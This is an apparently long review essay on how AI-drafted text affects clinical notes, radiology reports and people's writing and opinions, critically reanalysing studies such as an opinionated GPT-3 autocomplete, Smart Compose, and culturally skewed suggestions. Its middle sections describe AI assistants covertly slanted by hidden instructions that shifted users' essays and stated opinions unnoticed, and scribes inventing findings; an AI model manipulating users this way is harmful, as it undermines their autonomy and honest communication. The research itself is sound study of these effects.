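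The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, whether or not it was real. That should help readers catch invented findings, but it can't mark real ones that a draft omits. The study had three readers, too few to show that drafts are safe. Four of its seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* shows why hospitals may still want such drafts. Radiologists diagnosed brain MRI cases alone and then with suggestions from the language model DeepSeek-R1. With the suggestions, they changed 104 of 500 diagnoses from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, raising their accuracy from about 77% to 93%. The 24 new errors were about 6% of the diagnoses they had got right alone.

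Reports that radiologists write without AI also contain errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study of chest X-rays in which evaluators judged that 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports missed a finding. A fair test of AI drafts would compare errors in signed reports written with and without them.

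### A splint that nobody applied

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared notes by six emergency physicians in Seoul who each covered the same 50 cases twice. They first wrote every note manually. After an hour's break, they got the cases again in a different order, with an AI draft already in the record as the default text for them to edit.

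The edited notes were closer to the AI drafts than to the same physicians' manual notes, with an average overlap of 0.83 versus 0.69 on a version of ROUGE that accounts for word order. Only one physician's edited notes were slightly closer to his or her own earlier ones. Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. A discharge note mostly summarises information already in the record, which may explain why drafts saved time here but not in the patient inbox.

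Emergency physicians who didn't know how each note was written rated the edited drafts as more correct than the manual notes (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5), and the unedited drafts as more correct than both (4.45). Editing may have introduced mistakes, but the raters agreed poorly about correctness, and the differences were no longer significant when the researchers used only each rater's first 50 cases.

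The researchers then searched the 50 drafts for errors. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted this, and the least experienced left it in. All six had written up the same patient by hand earlier that day, so they had a better chance of noticing the error than a doctor who starts from the draft.

Six drafts left something out, but physicians had left out the same item in 21 of their 36 manual notes on these cases, which suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant. Song and colleagues checked whether physicians removed the invented splint, but they don't report whether anyone added the missing information.

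### What clinicians correct in notes, and what happens after signing

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note from it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed changes to drafts from 200 consultations. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, including orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Style changes were much rarer (7.2%).

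Clinicians change the content of AI-drafted notes as well as the wording. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that they edit the assessment and plan most heavily, and that some use the drafts only for sections they consider reliable. But an edit log contains only the errors that clinicians noticed, and frequent corrections may result from careful clinicians, poor drafts or both. To count the errors that clinicians missed, researchers need to compare the signed note with a recording of the consultation.

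Some errors are easy to miss. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, found 19 false or misleading statements in AI drafts. Twelve were mostly old information presented as current, such as an earlier measurement of how much help a patient needed. A clinician who checks the record will find that measurement and may not notice its date. Six were inventions, such as illnesses the patient didn't have, and the evaluators classed five of these as major. Omissions are also common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found them in the output of all six scribes it tested.

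An error in a signed note can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that other clinicians copy text from signed notes and that other AI tools use it as input. At Stanford, for example, the tool that drafts replies to patients reads the last clinic note. If a scribe invents a penicillin allergy and the doctor signs the note, the next draft reply may warn the patient about penicillin. A doctor who checks that reply against the chart will find the allergy in the signed note and may miss the error.

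Better models should leave clinicians fewer errors to catch. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from the hospital's own systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts needed less editing, but the study didn't measure safety.

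Chen and colleagues worry that clinicians will become less vigilant as they come to trust the drafts. If 70 of every 1,000 drafts are dangerous and clinicians catch 90% of them, seven reach patients. If a better model produces only 20 dangerous drafts per 1,000 but clinicians then catch only 65% of them, seven still reach patients.

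## Writing with an opinionated autocomplete: what people write and what they then believe

A doctor can check the dose in a draft reply against the patient's chart, but someone writing about whether social media is good for society can check a suggestion only against her own opinion, which she may still be forming as she writes. The suggestion could change her essay, her opinion or both. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested for both effects in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by giving people an autocomplete that favoured one side.

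### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers recruited 1,506 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to write at least five sentences in reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, shown on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an autocomplete based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which mostly produced arguments for social media in one group and against it in the other.

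When a writer stopped typing for about 1.5 seconds, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear at the cursor in grey text, letter by letter. The writer could accept it one word at a time, ask for another or keep typing.

The researchers created the slant with one line of instruction, which the software placed before the writer's text without showing it to her. In early trials, the model's suggestions stopped supporting the assigned side when a writer argued strongly for the other one, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. Judges rated 86% of the model's complete sentences as supporting the intended side, but only 62% of its endings to sentences the writer had begun, presumably because her opening words limited what could follow.

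### Slanted essays and smaller changes of opinion

Another 500 people judged the essays sentence by sentence. Without the assistant, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that sentences were 2.04 times more likely to argue "good" with the favourable assistant and 2.0 times more likely to argue "bad" with the critical one. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios rather than ratios of probabilities. If so, the favourable assistant raised the share of "good" sentences from 28% to about 44%, not 57%.

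Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and another 25% jointly with the model, typically by starting a sentence and accepting the suggested ending. The model wrote only 11.5% of sentences entirely by itself.

After writing, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the group without an assistant, 35% said it was and 33% said it wasn't. With the favourable assistant, 45% said it was. The effect on survey answers was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one, compared with about 0.5 for the essays. The comparison is rough because the essays and survey used different scales, but the assistants clearly changed what people wrote more than what they said they believed.

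The researchers waited until the end to ask what participants had thought before the task, because asking beforehand might have made people feel committed to the view they stated. The assistant shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so some participants apparently misreported their earlier opinion.

### People who accepted little or nothing

About one in four participants with an assistant accepted none of its text. If their opinions also shifted, reading the suggestions was enough to change them, but Jakesch and colleagues don't report results for this group separately. Simply comparing this group with the control group would be misleading, because people who already agreed with the suggestions accepted more of them.

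Suppose that half the participants like social media and half don't, and that an assistant that favours it changes nobody's mind. Of 100 people who use the assistant, 20 critics and five supporters reject all its suggestions. Only 20% of these 25 people like social media, compared with 50% of the control group, so the assistant would seem to have turned them against it. A fair comparison needs a reliable measure of what people thought beforehand, which the experiment lacks.

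The closest available evidence on people who accept little suggested text comes from people who wrote slowly. On a scale from −1 (every sentence argues "bad") to 1 (every sentence argues "good"), the assistants shifted the average essay by 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. Some people therefore probably accepted text to finish sooner, but haste can't explain the whole effect. Slow writers may still have accepted a lot of text, so this doesn't show what happens to people who accept little.

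### How many noticed the slant

Among participants whose own view matched the assistant's, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among those whose view it opposed, 30% disagreed and more than half agreed. Only 34% of participants on the assistant's side, and about 20% of those who were not, thought that it had inspired or changed their argument.

The question probably understates how many people noticed the slant. It combined two judgments, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no clear way to say so. Still, most participants didn't report anything wrong with suggestions that nearly always took the same side.

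### How suggestions enter an essay

Keystroke logs don't record what writers were thinking. Bhat and colleagues therefore had 19 new participants write with a similar assistant, then played each session back to its writer and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also reanalysed 1,291 of the original sessions, 829 of them with an assistant. The figures from that reanalysis come from the same experiment, so they are not an independent replication.

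The interviews suggested a three-step process, which the researchers call "reactive writing". First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention, often while she is still working out her next point. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Another, a trained writer, typed faster to stop suggestions from appearing.

The logs fit this account. Writers took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. The median writer took 25% of her text from the AI and saved about 10% of the time. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session, compared with 72 seconds when Bhat and colleagues simulated them during the control group's pauses. Writers probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions. The Groningen clinicians also spent less time writing but more time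 reading when they kept a draft.

The time saving is less certain than the share of accepted text. It was statistically significant for both assistants, but not by much (p = 0.029 and p = 0.017). The reported degrees of freedom also imply about 1,515 sessions, which is more than the original experiment had.

In the second step, writers decided whether to include a suggestion by asking whether they agreed with it, rather than whether it was the point they most wanted to make. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said that suggestions were "more like a default", and a third would "leave it in" if they agreed, as though the grey text were already part of the essay.

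A writer can agree with every sentence she accepts and still end up with an essay that misrepresents her view. Suppose she believes that social media has five benefits and five harms, and would write about three of each on her own. An assistant biased against social media suggests four of the harms. She agrees with all four and accepts them, which leaves room for only two benefits. Her essay is now critical of social media, although her view is balanced. This may be why so few participants noticed the slant, since they were checking individual suggestions rather than the overall selection.

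The third step is to personalise the text. Participants shortened suggestions, swapped in words they would normally use and added their own experiences, but they usually kept the main idea. One accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then wrote about their own life to explain why. The same participant was unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and so deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society". The edit changed the meaning but kept the claim that social media is good.

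Even suggestions that participants rejected sometimes influenced what they wrote about. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments to its points.

Two participants read the early suggestions in full but later in the session began to press Tab without reading to the end. Three others found the assistant a constant intrusion.

The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often. The interviewers stopped the replay when a suggestion appeared and asked questions such as what it had made the participant think. That may have led participants to overstate the suggestions' influence.

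### Topics that spread beyond the accepted text

To see whether the pattern held across the logged sessions, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as mental health, privacy and staying in touch with family. With the critical assistant, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of suggestions and 14.5% of the final text. The writers wrote about half of that text themselves.

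Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a participant would write about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when counting only text that participants typed themselves. For a topic that 20% of people would otherwise mention, these ratios would raise the share to about 50% and 29%, respectively. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it, about two of them the writer's own.

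These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the suggestions continued whatever the writer had already typed. Someone who begins with her teenage son's phone addiction will get suggestions about addiction, but she would have written about it anyway. Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is "not strictly causal".

The comparison between groups avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. Essays written with the critical assistant contained more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group's essays, while those written with the favourable one contained more about global connections. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about. It is still unclear how much of the change in the text people wrote themselves came from suggestions they had read but not accepted.

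### Four explanations of the opinion shift

It is fairly easy to see why the essays changed, but harder to see why the survey answers did, because a participant could have accepted convenient sentences and then reported the opinion she already held. There are at least four explanations for the shift in the survey.

**Persuasion by arguments.** The suggestions may have contained convincing points that participants hadn't considered. One interviewee said that a suggestion "kinda convinced" them that the drawbacks were greater, and another would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without help. If this is the cause, people who only read the suggestions should also change their minds, especially if the arguments are new to them.

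Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant's arguments fully explain why writers' views changed. They expected arguments to change views gradually, but the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because the first suggestion could appear before that sentence was complete, and one good argument may be enough to change a view. The slant of a sentence also doesn't show when its writer's belief changed.

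Reading alone can change opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 7,996 people for their stance on political proposals before and after they read short paragraphs. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position, on a 100-point scale, than human-written ones did.

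Arguing openly with a chatbot may change people's opinions more than autocomplete does. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one and 33% after talking to one that always agreed. Much of the change therefore had nothing to do with opposition. Each group had fewer than 30 people. People can also see when a chatbot is arguing against them, whereas autocomplete offers to finish their own sentences.

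People tend to find arguments more convincing when they have produced or elaborated on them, an effect called self-persuasion. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence about social media and loneliness, then adds a story about her sister, has supplied her own evidence for the claim. A related idea, self-perception theory, is that people without firm views infer them from their own behaviour. If she has just written an essay criticising social media, she concludes that she must be critical of it.

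Both versions predict that writing shifts opinions more than reading does, and that people who elaborate on the suggestions shift most. The interviews and the topics in self-written text show that people did elaborate, but not that elaborating changed their minds. Jakesch and colleagues point out that the model strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions. Those people were more likely to agree with the views it suggested in the first place, so this finding can't settle whether elaborating changed their minds.

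Writers may have anchored on the first suggestion, so that it set the direction of their thinking even if they rejected it. This would explain why essays leaned to one side from the start and why people who disagreed with a suggestion still wrote about its topic. If so, the first suggestion should have more influence than later ones, but the experiment can't test this because each assistant kept the same slant throughout. Researchers could test it by showing half the writers a favourable suggestion first and the other half a critical one, then giving everyone the same mixture of both.

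A participant who has just argued that social media is harmful may feel awkward saying the opposite a minute later, so her survey answer could change without her opinion changing. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask the main question immediately after the writing task, which should have reduced this pressure, but the delay was short because the whole study took about six minutes on average. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so few can have been trying to give the researchers the result they wanted, but people can also want to be consistent for their own sake.

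The misreported earlier opinions fit either explanation. A person who wanted to seem consistent would claim to have held her new view all along, and a person who had changed her mind without noticing would sincerely say the same.

Experiments that separate reading, writing and answering the survey would tell the explanations apart more clearly:

| Explanation | Read the suggestions, write nothing | Write a one-sided essay without suggestions | Answer an unrelated survey weeks later |
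|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by arguments | Opinion shifts | Little shift | Shift lasts if people remember the arguments |
| Self-persuasion | Little shift | Opinion shifts | Shift may last |
| Anchoring | Opinion shifts, mostly after the first suggestion | Little shift | Shift probably fades |
| Consistency | No shift | Answers shift | No shift |

Several of these processes probably operated together. Given the topic data, the suggestions likely brought some considerations to mind and crowded out others, which would have influenced both the essay and the survey answer. A desire for consistency could have added to the effect. Of the four processes, consistency is the most important to rule out, because if it explained the whole shift, nobody's opinion would have changed.

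### Newer models and assistants without a deliberate slant

GPT-3 is now an old model, and few companies would instruct an autocomplete to argue one side of a political question. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out whether an effect was possible, so the size of the effect they found doesn't apply to ordinary products. Bhat and colleagues likewise limit their strongest conclusions to opinionated assistants.

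Writers seem to find newer models no easier to resist. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

Writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know who had written what judged the writers' political opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they saw the AI-assisted version. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to do this. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings about such distortions didn't reliably change how often people edited or preferred the AI's text.

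These writers had already put their opinion into words before they saw the AI's version, so the suggestion can't have interrupted their thinking. They accepted it anyway, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. In some cases it may have. A clear paragraph can seem more extreme than a muddled one simply because readers can tell what the writer thinks.

The slant was also hard to remove. In a third experiment, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the added extremity. The added extremity fell by 55% when researchers generated several versions and chose the one predicted to distort the stance least, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. A company that trains its assistant on users' preferences would therefore have little reason to fix the problem.

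These experiments show that people accept text that misstates their views even when nobody designed it to. They measured how readers saw the writers and didn't test whether the writers' own opinions changed, so they don't show that an ordinary assistant changes what its users believe.

An assistant can also make a writer seem less opinionated. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who let the model write much of their essay were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than people who had no AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of essays without AI were neutral, for example, about 51% of those written with heavy use would be.

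Participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been happier to let it write. Participants who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar to the control group's. That is reassuring for light users, but the same self-selection could explain it.

The models had different information, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Röttger and colleagues gave the model the writer's position, and it then argued that position more forcefully. In the other experiment, participants could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, and a model given no position may well discuss both sides. An assistant without a deliberate slant might therefore exaggerate a user's stated opinion and dilute an unstated one.

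In a smaller experiment, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people completed one writing task with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion brought their wording and the sentiment they expressed about particular points closer to the AI's. Overall similarity in meaning rose only slightly, from 0.642 to 0.676, and the increase was not significant (p = 0.086), though a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect. Of the four measures, only sentiment would clearly remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The influence was stronger when the AI gave a complete answer to an analytical question than when it offered a starting point for creative writing.

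### Paid participants and an immediate survey

Participants in the original experiment earned $1.50 however carefully they wrote, which gave them a reason to accept suggestions and finish. The larger effect among fast writers suggests that some did. People who write under their own names, or about something that affects their lives, may be more careful. But plenty of real writing is also quick and careless, and someone replying to a stranger online may take less care than a study participant. Röttger and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so their study has the same limitation, though they report similar distortions after excluding topics that writers knew or cared little about.

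A more serious limitation is that Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions only once, in the same session as the writing. They think the shift was probably temporary and no larger than what people ordinarily experience from advertising. They also rightly told participants about the slant afterwards and invited them to read arguments on both sides, which would have complicated any later measurement.

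Researchers can test how long such effects last by repeating the survey later. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an experiment on correcting misconceptions through conversations with AI, did this after ten days and again after two months. Dropout by the second survey ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the group. A writing experiment could do the same, ideally with a survey that people don't connect with their essay, which would also help rule out consistency as the explanation.

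The participants wrote one short post with the assistant. Someone who uses autocomplete every day may see new suggestions before the influence of the old ones wears off, so even an effect that fades could matter. Repetition could also weaken the influence if regular users learn to recognise the slant or grow tired of the suggestions, like the three irritated participants in the interviews.

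## Suggested text without a deliberate stance: tone, stereotypes and cultural style

Jakesch and colleagues instructed their assistant to take a side. Most suggestions in email programs and on phone keyboards come from models that have no such instruction and only predict the likely next words. These predictions can still be biased, for example towards accepting an invitation or calling a nurse "her", and experiments have found that people's writing often shifts in the same direction.

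### Google's suggested replies and sentences

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a feature of Inbox, an email app Google offered at the time. It showed three short replies to a message, and the user could choose one with a single tap. People used it for 10% of the replies they sent from phones. The total includes replies to messages for which the software suggested nothing, so the 10% isn't an acceptance rate. The software offered suggestions for about 11% of incoming messages, skipping newsletters, sensitive topics and open-ended questions. The paper doesn't report how often people chose a suggestion when they saw one.

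The model strongly favoured positive replies. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of its ten highest-scoring replies accepted the invitation and the other asked what time. Kannan and colleagues think this reflects how people write email, where acceptances may be more common and refusals less direct. They wanted to give users a real choice, so if the top suggestions included an acceptance but no refusal, the software replaced the third one with a refusal, such as "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

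Of the suggestions used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third, which usually held the reply added for variety. When Google switched off its rules for variety and showed the three replies it scored as most likely, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms.

Google also found it worthwhile to show slightly too many suggestions, reasoning that an unused one does very little harm. It does take little of the user's time, but the interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest that even a rejected suggestion can change the text.

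*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a second feature, which completes sentences as the user types. Google said it saved users over a billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, so the average saving was roughly one character per user per week or less, though the feature worked in only five languages.

Smart Compose showed a suggestion only when the model's confidence score was high enough. To avoid revealing anyone's private information, Google also checked that the model had memorised only phrases that many people use. These sensible precautions favour stock phrases over wording particular to the writer.

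To bring some individuality back, Google trained a small extra model on each user's sent mail and blended its predictions with those of the general model:

$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha P_{\text{personal}} + (1 - \alpha) P_{\text{global}}$$

If α is 0, every user's suggestions come from the general model alone. In tests, suggestions were most likely to match what people had actually written when α was 0.4. After "Will this work for sm", the general model proposed "all group?", while the blended model proposed "artcompose?" on a test account. After launch, the click-through rate rose by about 6% in relative terms, so a rate of 30% would have become 31.8%.

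Testing also revealed a gender bias about occupations. After a sentence about meeting an investor, the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", and after the same sentence about a nurse it suggested "her". Google removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. Writers then have to choose the pronoun themselves, and their own assumptions about nurses can still affect that choice.

The length of a suggestion also affects how people write. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) reports that Fu and colleagues compared whole-email suggestions with single-sentence ones. People who got whole emails acted as editors and finished faster, while those who got sentences wrote more original content and felt more in control.

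### Shorter captions and kinder reviews

Even single-word suggestions can change a text. In *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each caption 12 images and varied the keyboard's suggestions. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions and used fewer words the system hadn't predicted. They also typed faster, although fast typists gained less.

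This happens because a predictive keyboard offers the most predictable words in context, so a writer who follows it will tend to write something predictable. Harvard SEAS, the researchers' engineering school, describes the resulting captions as literally less colourful. For example, someone who wants to write "a red train" might type "a", see "train" suggested and tap it, which gives her an acceptable caption without "red".

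Each person wrote under several conditions, so a group of terser writers can't explain why captions were shorter with suggestions. Shorter captions aren't always worse, and some writers may have dropped unnecessary words.

Suggestions can also change the tone. In an earlier experiment, *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) found that people wrote more positive reviews when the keyboard's suggestions were skewed positive, and more negative ones when they were skewed negative. The researchers created that skew on purpose. Google's model had a skew towards positive replies that was not deliberate, so an ordinary keyboard could plausibly make reviews slightly more positive than their writers intended.

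### Indian writers with an American-leaning model

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned some participants in each country to get GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, shown in grey soon after they paused while writing.

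The instructions to the model didn't mention any culture. In a preliminary test, adding "Give American suggestions" made no visible difference, because the model already defaulted to Western suggestions. It switched to Indian ones when the text so far had an Indian context.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with suggestions | 36 | 29 |
| Suggestions accepted, averaged over tasks | 25% | 19% |
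| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Average time per task without suggestions | 278 s | 232 s |
| Average time per task with suggestions | 180 s | 161 s |

Pooling all 12,015 suggestions gives a much lower acceptance rate, 12.3%, probably because steady typists see many suggestions and accept few. Participants dismissed 69% of the rejected suggestions within half a second, probably by continuing to type without reading them. Excluding those raises the pooled rate to about 31%, assuming nobody accepted a suggestion that quickly.

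Indians saved 99 seconds per task on average and Americans saved 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans gained more from the AI, because Indians did worse on a different measure, which divides each writer's speed in words per second by the number of suggestions accepted.

The measure is misleading because it divides a writer's whole speed, including the speed they would have had without help, by the number of suggestions they accepted. Suppose two people type 0.30 words a second unaided and each accepted suggestion adds 0.02. The first accepts three suggestions and reaches 0.36, or 0.12 per suggestion. The second accepts six and reaches 0.42, or 0.07 per suggestion. The second writer gained twice as much speed in total and the same amount from each suggestion, but scores lower. Agarwal and colleagues limited the comparison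 to essays with no more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

They also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. The significance test treated 100 random resamples of the same essays as if they were independent observations. The resampled percentages varied by four or five points, so a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

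### How the Indian essays changed

The evidence on style is stronger. The researchers measured how alike two essays were by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computing the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less.

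That could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, that Americans wrote more like Indians, or that both wrote more like GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared essays written with suggestions in each country with essays written without them in the other. Suggestions moved Indians towards the Americans' natural style by d = 0.22, and Americans towards the Indians' by d = 0.12. Both groups probably moved towards the model's style, which was closer to the American one to begin with. The p-values for these comparisons are too small because each essay appears in many pairs, but the direction of the shifts fits the other results.

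The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to predict which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5% for essays written with them. For the email to the boss, which gives little reason to mention food or festivals, accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the people with suggestions, so those emails contained little that identified the writer's country. There were only 65 of these emails, so the exact figure is uncertain.

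Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. Suggestions reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both countries, and the reduction in the Indian essays wasn't statistically significant. Indians repeated words more than Americans when they wrote alone, but this difference in vocabulary disappeared with suggestions.

Some essays written with AI suggestions were also less specific in content. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali with their family, while an essay written with suggestions called the festival a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". A writer without suggestions described chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and a chutney made from dates, while an essay written with suggestions mentioned biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

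Agarwal and colleagues somewhat overstate this loss. They say that details such as bursting firecrackers were absent from the AI-assisted essays, but the assisted Diwali essay they print mentions lighting lamps and bursting fireworks. The assisted biryani essay names a regional variety, from Hyderabad. Both writers seem to have typed these details themselves, between suggestions.

It's less clear whether suggestions changed what people chose to write about. The first food suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi, and none of the 24 without them did. Christmas was about equally popular in both groups (13.9% with suggestions, 12.5% without). Indian public figures appeared in 44% of the essays with suggestions and 54% of those without, a difference too small to mean much in groups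 of this size.

Indian participants' writing may have changed more simply because they accepted more AI text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this but regard heavier reliance as part of the cultural difference, rather than something to correct for. That is reasonable for studying what happens when such a tool goes on sale in India, but it doesn't show that a given sentence of AI text affects an Indian writer more than an American one. A third arm with a model set up to suggest Indian references would have helped to separate the effect of accepting more text from the effect of each sentence.

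Newer models may cover Indian festivals better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o could already produce Indian suggestions when the context called for them. Its main problem was that it had no information about the writer when it made its first suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues recommend asking users for writing samples or a short profile, an idea similar to Smart Compose's personal model.

### Suggestions that go against a stereotype

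*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) tested how far developers could counter stereotypes by changing a model's suggestions. In the study, 414 people each wrote seven short stories on a phone, continuing from given openings. Of these, 74 wrote without help, and the other 340 saw up to three suggested next words from the language model Llama 2 above the keyboard. For each story, the researchers secretly instructed the model either to follow a stereotype or to go against it, for example by making a doctor a man or a woman.

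The table shows how many stereotypical characters people wrote for each one that broke the stereotype.

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions that follow the stereotype | Suggestions that go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner (man or woman) | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President (man or woman) | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor (man or woman) | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's spouse (woman or man) | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
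| Sherry's spouse (man or woman) | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Suggestions that followed the stereotype made no significant difference, presumably because most people would have written the same thing anyway. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Without suggestions, the ratio of male to female presidents was 14.7, which implies 44 men and only three women, so one or two more stories about women would have changed it a lot.

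Suggestions that went against the stereotype had a clear effect in every story except the one about Joe's wedding, where the change wasn't significant. But stereotypical characters remained more common in all five rows, even though the model suggested only the alternative.

People were also significantly more likely to reject a word that would make the president or the detective's partner a woman than one that would make the character a man. In the wedding stories, they rejected words that would marry Joe to a man more often than words that would marry Sherry to a woman. Baumler and Daumé can't entirely rule out that writers were reacting to how surprising a word was at that point in the sentence rather than to the character's gender.

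Some writers apparently took one part of a suggestion and dropped another. The model sometimes suggested a president who was female and threatening. Participants who received suggestions wrote more female presidents than those who didn't, but they made them benevolent. Only 22 of 412 president stories had a threatening president of either gender.

The suggestions came from the same model, in the same place and at the same length, but writers' acceptance of them depended on whether they fitted what the writer already expected. These results suggest that people don't simply accept whatever they are shown. In the social media experiment, however, the assistant shifted essays about equally in both directions. Baumler and Daumé offer two explanations for the difference. People may hold stereotypes more firmly than opinions about social media, and a single word may influence a writer less than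 a whole sentence does.

They also estimate the effect of a more balanced model by drawing a straight line between their two extreme conditions. If the model suggested men and women equally often, about 25.5% of the detectives' partners would be women. That is close to the real share of women among American detectives (26.3% in 2023), but a developer who wanted parity couldn't reach it through suggestions alone.

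The setting may have affected how much people relied on the suggestions. Participants were finishing a story that someone else had begun, so few probably had a firm plan for it. They got a warning if they took more than 90% of a story's words from the suggestions, and 28.5% of those with suggestions saw it at least once. People with the most basic English relied on the suggestions most. If Indian writers were less comfortable in English than Americans, that might also help explain their higher acceptance rate in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

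### Translators who start from a machine draft

A text can improve by moving closer to a suggested draft. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013), Green, Heer and Manning had professional translators work from English into Arabic, French or German, sometimes correcting a machine translation and sometimes starting from scratch. With the machine draft, the translators worked faster, produced better translations on average, and used wording closer to the machine's.

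Translators can check a suggestion against the source text, but people writing essays about food and festivals have no such text. If a machine's phrase is good, keeping it is the right decision, and when two competent translators both keep it, their work becomes more similar without any loss to the reader. Only the writer knows what their own Diwali is like, so an essay that moves towards the model's version of the festival may read more smoothly but be less true to the writer's experience.

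### After the suggestions stop

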